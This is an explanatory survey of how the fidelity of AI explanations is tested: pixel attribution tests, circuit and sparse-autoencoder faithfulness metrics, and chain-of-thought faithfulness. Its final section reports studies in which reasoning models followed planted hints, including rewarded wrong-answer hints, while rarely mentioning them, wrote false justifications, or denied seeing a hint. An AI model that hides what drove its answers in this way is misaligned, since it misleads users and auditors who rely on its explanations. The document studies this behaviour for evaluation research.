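Singh and colleagues propose a score that subtracts the share of the image a map marks as important. It separates the two maps, giving the smaller one 0.617 and the larger one −0.019, but it assumes that a smaller explanation is better. If a classifier really used most of the picture, an accurate map would lose points for showing it. The score also needs a cut-off for what counts as important, and Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the one that gives the highest score for each model and dataset.

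The deletion test may be right to give these maps equal scores if each map is only meant to rank pixels by importance. But if the maps are meant to mark only important pixels, the test failed to check whether they do.

### The same word covers different claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement has this cause. They describe a fidelity test as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight existing tests in this form, each time preserving the original test's ranking of explanations. Six of them look like this:

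| Test | Altered inputs | Good result | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Many sampled changes to the input | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger attributions go with larger falls in the score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Deletion curve (2015 version) | The top regions removed, one more each time | The score falls | Average |
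| PGI | Noise added to the top features | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | The score stays high | Single comparison |

Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve both treat a fall in the model's score as a good result, and differ only in the inputs they compare. PGI also treats a rise as a good result, so it can favour a feature that counted against the prediction.

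An explanation has fidelity if what it claims about the model is accurate, but this definition doesn't settle these choices, because the same explanation can be read as making different claims. The rationale "debt" may mean that the refusal depended on debt, or that debt alone was enough for a refusal. An attribution can be read as a prediction of how far the score will move, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the top few.

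Their proof that tests can conflict, mentioned in the previous section, uses a model with four features. The score is 20 when all four are present. It falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 when the first, second, third or fourth feature is missing. These are three attributions for that output, with the top two features serving as the rationale:

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
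|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1, 2} | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2, 3} | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution correctly predicts the effect of removing each feature alone. But features 1 and 2 do almost nothing without the others, so keeping only those two leaves a score of 1. Keeping features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, the best of the three pairs. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score the most, to 1. Every number in the table is exact, so more samples or a cleaner procedure would not make the tests agree.

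Shanklin and colleagues consider two other explanations for the disagreement. The first is that researchers might hold rival ideas of fidelity, as they do of fairness. They reject this because all eight tests judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The second is that the tests might be imperfect measurements of one quantity. They reject this as the main cause because their rewritten tests are exact definitions of different quantities.

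Shanklin and colleagues' argument against rival concepts of fidelity is weaker than it looks, because their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. It excludes retraining, and would also exclude any test of the model's internal workings. A researcher who thinks an explanation must describe the model's internal steps does hold a rival concept of fidelity. But Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of test they studied, and within those limits it is convincing.

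Fidelity tests can also disagree because of measurement error. The choice of reference input, for example, may be part of the claim or part of the measuring procedure. In "Compared with this approved applicant, debt counted against you", the approved applicant is part of the claim, so using a different applicant would change the claim. When a researcher blacks out pixels only to remove them, the colour is part of the procedure, and a ranking that changes with the replacement colour is a sign of measurement error.

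### Can a good reason for choosing a test make it reliable?

Some researchers have drawn a harsher conclusion from the disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which found that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned whether fidelity is "a sensible design goal", at least for networks that process graphs.

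Shanklin and colleagues reply that how an explanation is used can justify choosing one test over another. They consider the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. For a refused loan, they argue that these considerations favour using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but they find no clear answer on how to divide an effect that two factors produce jointly.

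This answers the objection that choosing a test is arbitrary, but not the objection that tests are unreliable. A test needs both a suitable claim and a procedure that measures it properly. A developer may have a good reason to ask whether a few words are enough to support a prediction, but the original soft sufficiency test would still have rewarded random numbers for keeping more words. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is a separate question from theirs, which they say comes first.

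On present evidence, fidelity tests are most trustworthy when each altered input is one the model could ordinarily receive, such as the same applicant with a different but realistic debt. The computer-generated FunnyBirds pictures come close to this. Insertion scores on photographs deserve more caution, and a deletion ranking is credible only if it holds when the deleted parts are replaced with something else.

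### What to report with a fidelity score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They don't count dependence on the reference input as a fault in itself. It becomes one when researchers fail to name the reference, or present the result as the only correct attribution. Shanklin and colleagues add that researchers should justify their choice of test. Together with the failures described above, this suggests that a careful report should state:

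- the model, the exact score being explained (a probability and a logit can give different results) and what counts as a feature, such as a pixel, a word or a group of columns
- the claim being tested and why it matters for the intended use
- the reference input, how many features the test changes at once, how much of the input it keeps and how unusual the altered inputs are
- how the test judges and combines the results, with the number of samples, the random seeds and the spread between runs
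- the result for a random explanation on the same test, the result with a second reference input and the outcome of a random-weights check
- at least one measure of stability, and any overlap between the way the explainer was trained and the way it was tested

For the bank's formula, the main part of such a report takes only a few lines. The attribution assigns 2 points to each extra unit of income and −3 to each extra unit of debt. The test replaces the refused applicant's income or debt with the approved applicant's, one at a time, and averages the squared errors in the predicted changes. The attribution's infidelity is 0, compared with 1 for an attribution that swaps the two contributions to the gap. Both results stay the same if the reference is instead the borderline applicant with income 2 and debt 1, provided the attributions per unit don't change. The report should also explain that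 the test changes one feature at a time because replacing both together with the approved applicant's values would hide the swapped attribution's error.

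## Does an explanation follow the model's internal computation?

Two models can return the same score for every input and still compute it differently. For example, one bank's software might compute 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1 in a single step, while another's first computes a surplus, income − debt, and then takes 2 × surplus − debt − 1. The two formulas agree for every applicant, so no test that only changes the input can tell them apart. But the explanation "the model first compares her income with her debt" is true only of the second.

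Telling them apart requires an ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a model to see what changes. The refused applicant, with income 3 and debt 2, has a surplus of 1. Replacing her surplus with the approved applicant's, which is 3, and leaving her debt unchanged raises her score from −1 to 3. This replacement can't be made in the first bank's software, because it doesn't compute a surplus.

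Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically although one relies on sound reasoning and the other on brittle shortcuts. Applicants might not care about the difference if the models agreed on every possible input, but researchers can only compare models on a limited set of inputs.

### High scores by another route

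A single network can also reach one answer by different internal routes. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that this can inflate the insertion score, which rises when the top-ranked pixels alone are enough to recover the prediction. In what they call pathway rerouting, a partial picture gets the right class through internal features that did little for the original photograph. Their demonstration has four steps:

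1. **Optimise an attribution for the test.** For each photograph, an algorithm searches for masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture while giving the predicted class the highest possible score. Each mask lies inside the next larger one, and their average ranks the pixels.
2. **Find the channels that support the original prediction.** A channel is one of the feature detectors in a layer. With the full photograph as input, the procedure repeatedly switches off whichever channel in the last feature layer lowers the predicted class's probability most. It stops when the probability has fallen to half or less.
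3. **Ablate those channels and repeat the insertion test.**
4. **Divide the new insertion score by the old one.** The ratio, ρ, is the share of the score that survives.

On ImageNet photographs, the optimised rankings had insertion scores of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods. But after the ablation, the optimised rankings retained 79.3% of their score on VGG16 and 82.2% on ResNet-50, while eight established methods retained 36–42% and 38–46%.

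Switching off those channels at least halved the probability for the full photograph, because the procedure chose them for that effect. The optimised partial pictures kept about 80% of their score, so they depend less on those channels than the photograph does. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 left the scores of all methods almost unchanged (ρ ≈ 0.995).

Zhang and McMillan also ran the algorithm on an all-black picture to find a mask that made the model predict each of 999 classes. It succeeded for 94.7% of them on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet-50. The picture contains no object to explain, so the pattern that triggers the class comes from the mask, which blends the black with the colour that replaces removed pixels.

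A third check, activation similarity, compares a layer's values for the partial picture with its values for the full photograph. One version, cosine similarity, is 1 when the two sets of values point in the same direction. On VGG16 it was 0.344 for the optimised rankings and 0.561 for RISE. But low similarity alone doesn't show rerouting. Integrated gradients had an even lower similarity of 0.260, with an ordinary ρ of 0.357. Its partial pictures hardly ever triggered the class, so there was little prediction to reroute.

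### A filter against rerouting

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, acts during the search for the masks. It compares each internal value for the partial picture with the value for the original photograph, and blocks any part of a step that would push the two further apart. If a unit has the value 0.2 for the photograph and 0.5 for the partial picture, the filter lets a step lower the 0.5 but not raise it. A looser version only stops the search from switching on units that were inactive for the photograph. These are the results on VGG16:

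| Method | Insertion score | Share that survives (ρ) | Black pictures that reach the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | Not tested |
| Optimised, no filter | 0.729 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| Optimised, strict filter | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| Optimised, looser filter | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| Optimised, one-sided filter | 0.557 | 0.424 | 95.2% |

The strict filter lowers ρ to the level of established methods and still gives a higher insertion score than any of them. The one-sided filter passes the ρ test but fails the black-picture test almost completely, so neither test can replace the other.

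These results are evidence about what a search for high insertion scores finds. They don't show that ordinary attribution methods reroute, and the low ρ of those methods suggests that they mostly don't. Rerouting is a greater worry for an explainer trained on something close to the insertion test, such as Ra-NEM from the previous section, which Zhang and McMillan did not include.

Their internal test also has a reference problem. Setting a channel to zero can put the network into a state it would never reach on its own, and replacing the channel with its average sometimes gave ratios above 1. On a vision transformer, where they masked image patches instead of channels, the test separated the methods poorly. The unfiltered search scored 0.453, and two established methods scored 0.462 and 0.467. The black-picture test still clearly separated the search without the filter, at 99.5%, from the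 search with it, at 0.1%.

### Explanations that name parts of the model

Some explanations describe a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers say performs a particular task. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

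Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the most studied circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They examined how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

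The main tool for such work is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a second sentence with different names and saves the output of one head. The researcher then reruns the original sentence and overwrites that head's output with the saved one. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the head was carrying information about the names. The saved output has an advantage over zeros or random noise because the head produces it for some input. The combination can still be unnatural, since the other heads are processing a different sentence.

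### Fidelity, completeness and minimality

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Performance m is usually the logit difference, the raw score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A common definition, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, is:

circuit fidelity = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

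Here m(nothing) is the performance with every component ablated. A fidelity of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

Wang and colleagues added two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. To check this, they remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model, and compare what is left:

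incompleteness = |m(circuit without K) − m(full model without K)|

This should be small for every choice of K. A circuit is minimal if it has no useless parts, meaning that removing any one component changes performance in at least one situation, perhaps with other components also removed.

Suppose a model has four components, A, B, C and D, and a logit difference of 5, which falls to 1 when all four are ablated. Either A or B adds 3, but having both adds no more than having one. C adds 1, and D adds nothing.

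| Circuit | Logit difference | Fidelity | Largest incompleteness | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 4 | (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
| {A, C} | 5 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| {A, B, C} | 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| {A, B, C, D} | 5 | 1 | 0 | No, D is useless |

The circuit {A, C} has perfect fidelity but omits B. Removing A reveals the omission. The circuit's logit difference falls to 2, while B keeps the full model's logit difference at 5.

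GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. Their 26-head circuit, which includes these backups, had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87%. A simpler circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would have scored higher on fidelity alone despite being a less complete explanation.

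The larger circuit wasn't complete either. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole group at once, revealed no large gap between the circuit and the full model. But a search for the most damaging sets found an incompleteness of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. Checking every set is infeasible, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses a check that needs less compute, ablating the circuit and measuring the fidelity of the rest of the model. In the example, this fidelity is 0.75 without {A, C} and 0 without {A, B, C}. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for backups by combining two interventions. Ablating A in the working model changes nothing, because B takes over. Restoring A to a model with everything ablated raises the logit difference by 3, which shows that A can affect the output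 without B.

### The same circuit with a different ablation

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that used three unrelated names. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit with other reasonable choices. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave a median well above 100%, and some other combinations of choices gave results below 0%.

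The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 1.65 / 2.05, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher results, with a few sentences scoring tens of thousands of percent. The circuit could therefore average 87% and still behave quite unlike the model on many sentences.

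Part of the disagreement is about what the circuit should explain. Some components do the same thing for every sentence in the test, such as signalling that a name should come next. Setting them to zero removes that signal, while replacing them with an average preserves it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros if the circuit should also explain why the model outputs a name at all, and averages if it only has to explain which name.

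They confirmed this on tiny transformers built from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting it to zero, but not if it means using the connection's value from another input. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms used. The ablation value has the same double role as the reference input in an attribution, and a fidelity score means little unless the ablation value is reported with it.

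### What benchmarks find now

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits on equal terms. The benchmark replaces each component outside the circuit with its value for a prescribed second input. It measures fidelity for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

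The difference between CPR and CMD matters because a circuit can outperform its model. If fidelity is 0.8 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.2 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, which looks perfect, while CMD is 0.2. CMD is closer to this report's definition of fidelity, since a circuit that leaves out the parts that lower the model's performance misdescribes the model.

These are some of the CMD results. "Names" is the Mary and John task, and the science questions are school-level multiple choice:

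| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Estimate from integrated gradients, by connection | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Estimate from gradients, by whole component | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

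The best methods are nearly perfect on simple tasks but clearly worse on the science questions. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, although it measures each connection's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and the effect of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

They also trained a model with a known circuit and measured how reliably each method ranked true connections above false ones. A perfect method scores 1. The best method scored 0.81, random ranking 0.44 and exact patching 0.28. Yet exact patching had one of the best distances on GPT-2 small. A method can therefore find a circuit that reproduces one model's behaviour well but fail to recover the right parts of another model.

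A public competition on the benchmark brought small improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One team used stability to improve fidelity, by resampling the data and discarding connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. On the names task, this lowered CMD for GPT-2 small from 0.03, the score of the integrated-gradients method above, to 0.02. It did worse than the older method on multiple-choice questions about colours, where CMD for Llama was 0.45 instead of 0.14. Another team combined several methods and raised CPR on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. A CPR that far above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does.

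All of these scores compare two answers and ignore the model's other predictions. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely next words. A circuit can therefore pass a test limited to the top answers and still miss much else.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a more basic gap between fidelity and explanation. They mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. These were its fidelity scores, using the top 5% of connections:

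| Circuit found on | Fidelity on addition | Fidelity on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's task, but it is mostly the two specialised circuits combined rather than a single mechanism. Only 2% of its connections are in neither of them.

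The same can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variants. Circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a fidelity of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 on a question about the eighth object.

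They suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right because the grouping relies on the same importance estimates as the circuits.

### Features and what they leave out

An attention head often has several functions, so many researchers prefer to explain a model in terms of features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the values in a layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

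Mueller and colleagues tested whether such features match the steps of a proposed algorithm. Adding 17 and 25 by hand requires carrying a 1 to the tens, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If certain features store the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Averaged over layers, Llama gave the predicted answer in 38% of such tests with SAE features and 47% with ordinary neurons. In similar tests on easy science questions, where the features should store the chosen answer, the rates were 74% with SAE features and 85% with neurons. A method trained using the proposed algorithm did best on the carry, but it reached only 65% even in its best layer, so the carry explanation is at best a partial account of how the model adds.

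SAE features also never reproduce a layer exactly. In 2024, Marks and colleagues reported that their SAEs missed 1% to 15% of the variance, and they kept the missing part in their circuits as error terms. Fewer than 100 features and error terms then explained most of a small model's choice between singular and plural verbs, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Removing the error terms from the model's main information stream severely damaged the model's performance. They also cut one circuit to 86 parts so that people could annotate its diagram by hand, and the reduced circuit had a fidelity of 0.21.

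A high share of explained variance can hide a large error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in a layer. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which is easy to reproduce. The SAEs fail to explain 33.0% of the variance in the remaining directions, which the paper calls content. Content accounts for only about 11 of every 10,000 units of variance, so an error of 3.7 units is 0.04% of the total but a third of the content. Across the models tested, the SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained.

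Explained variance also doesn't measure whether the missing part matters to the output. A more direct test is to put the reconstructed values back into the model and run the rest of it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the resulting loss in next-word prediction as its main measure and explained variance as a secondary one. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) likewise treats the SAE plus the rest of the model as a stand-in whose predictions can be compared with the original's.

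A replacement model extends this idea to many layers. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, replaces a language model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which imitate the blocks using sparse features. Researchers can then trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Because the replacement is a surrogate model built part by part, its explanations are only as accurate as its imitation of the original. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of that work, reports that the largest replacement had the same most likely next word as the original on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The prompts and models differ too much for these figures to measure progress, and agreement on one word doesn't show that a replacement and its original reached it in the same way.

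When a replacement covers the whole model, errors too small to notice in one block can build up over layers and processing steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) therefore replaces all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator and compares the finished pictures. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer's performance stayed close to the original when only late layers were replaced, but fell when every layer was.

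Researchers who trace a single answer usually add error terms to make up the difference, and report how much of the explanation passes through them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model, meaning that roughly four fifths of the traced influence from input to output runs through features alone and the rest passes through errors that nobody has interpreted. The paper also reports a "graph completeness" of 0.95, which is the share of influence arriving at each step that doesn't come from an error term. This measure differs from Wang and colleagues' completeness and wouldn't reveal a missing backup.

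The meaning of a feature can also change with the data. Lee and colleagues describe a feature linked to refusing requests that researchers had found using chat conversations, but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They also imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to male doctors could stand for "doctor" or for "man", and no example in that text could show which. An auditor looking for gender bias would need to know, and could find out by testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor.

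## Do language models explain their own answers accurately?

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. It may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or give reasons afterwards when a user asks. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, produce a block of "thinking" before a shorter answer.

When a language model writes out its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning becomes part of the input it uses to produce the answer, so it can affect the answer. An explanation written afterwards comes too late to do so, and may or may not match how the model produced the answer.

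Either kind of explanation can sound right and be wrong about the model. Language models learn to explain from text that people wrote, and later from ratings of their answers. This training favours explanations that readers find convincing, without checking them against the model's computation.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which approves the applicant with income 3 and debt 2. A branch manager then adds a note to her file saying "I would turn her down." Now the model rejects her and gives the explanation that her debt is too high for her income. This explanation is relevant and may describe her finances fairly, but it omits the note that changed the decision.

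### Planting a hint

The hint test turns this situation into an experiment:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare a model's explanation with, but if they plant a cue in the prompt and it changes the answer, they know one cause of that answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who used cues such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the position of the right option. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

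In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications instead, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint in a question but denied seeing one.

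Young ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought in each case acknowledged relying on the hint. By this measure, 69.7% did, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

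A second procedure searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two procedures gave these results:

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
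| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Results for the professor hint depend heavily on the judging procedure. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the Claude judge classified only about half as acknowledging reliance on the professor's opinion. The procedure also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh by the first and first by the second.

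DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the studies. Mention rates are therefore much more useful for comparing models within one study than across studies. Some changes counted as effects of a hint may also have had another cause, because Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model that alternates between two answers across runs might have switched anyway.

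Users often see only the final answer, which acknowledges hints much less often than the thinking does. A rough keyword count found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the thinking and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

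### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

A chain of thought can mention everything relevant and still have no effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by editing the reasoning and having the model answer from the edited version. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their four edits:

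- **Early answering** removes some or all of the reasoning.
- **Adding mistakes** inserts an error and checks whether the answer changes.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning.
- **Filler tokens** replace the reasoning with meaningless text, such as dots.

If the answer survives when the reasoning is gone, the model probably didn't need it. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for truncation. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the importance of step i and everything after it is:

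log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives the answer, given the text to the right of the bar. Suppose the bank's model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 after its full reasoning. If the probability is 0.3 without the second step and everything after it, the result is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If it is still 0.85, the result is about 0.06, which means the first step had almost determined the answer. This measure resembles comprehensiveness, but it removes reasoning steps instead of words.

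Much of a reasoning model's text is unnecessary by this standard. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut short chains of thought that averaged 2,391 tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the model to answer. With only the first quarter of the text, the model still answered correctly nearly half of the problems it had originally solved. But how much the same reasoning appears to influence the answer can depend on the edit. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), cutting the last part affected answers less than inserting a wrong final value, which models often copied. The insertion test counts this copying as full fidelity, although copying a number is only a limited form of it.

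An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have corrected the planted mistake. The test counts this correction as a failure, even though a good reasoner would make it.

*CRoS* (2026) found signs of this problem when it used such tests as training rewards. Rewarding models for changing their answer after an inserted mistake reduced the share of chains with any self-correction to 12%, compared with 18% under ordinary training for correct answers. Steps that explored alternatives fell from 80% to 31%. Two rewards based on truncation shortened the average chain from 1,890 tokens to 350 and 316, and a smaller share of the remaining steps was informative. Truncation tests also can't show whether a model's answer changed because it lost the argument or because it lost the information in it.

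Editing tests seem mostly to measure how much a model relies on written reasoning to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues found that measured fidelity rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. They concluded that only models of a certain capability, "but no higher", produce faithful reasoning on a given task. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) pointed out that this result came from a single family of models. Its title refers to a second concern, that a model can seem unfaithful because it can already answer correctly without the reasoning, and so gives the same answer however the text is edited.

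*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern across languages. On knowledge questions, measured fidelity was higher in languages with less training material, at least when the edit inserted mistakes or paraphrased the reasoning. The more likely explanation is that models rely on the written steps when they can't recall the answer directly, not that they report their reasoning more honestly in those languages.

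### Does an omitted hint make the explanation false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. A chain of thought compresses a computation spread over many parts of a network into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. The reasoning it contains may still have influenced the answer. In the bank example, the model may have weighed the applicant's debt but left out that a manager's note prompted it to do so.

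They first repeated the hint test on three small language models, and it marked at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same explanations. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, with rates as high as 60%. Another test, by Tutek and colleagues, trains the model to forget one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the reasoning chains eligible for this test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

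Their most informative experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(no hint, hint-altered reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.10 when given no note and its original reasoning. Adding the note but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the note out but substituting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.45. Most of the note's influence then passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the note.

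With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger when tags in the question revealed the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it. So a chain of thought that omits the hint can still influence the answer.

But the sentence about the applicant's debt can push the model towards refusing her and still mislead an auditor, since the model wrote it because of the note. Whether the omission matters depends on the claim being tested, as it did for attributions. "These considerations led to the refusal" may be accurate, while "she would have been refused without the note" is false, and a reader could easily take the explanation to mean both. Zaman and Srivastava partly concede this. They call the hint test a useful measure of whether a model reports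 a known influence, but object to treating it as a measure of fidelity in general.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) warns that a chain of thought may appear sufficient for the answer, and correlate strongly with it, even when the model answers directly from the prompt. The paper therefore calls for evidence that the reasoning was necessary, and compares how strongly the answer depends on the prompt and on the reasoning.

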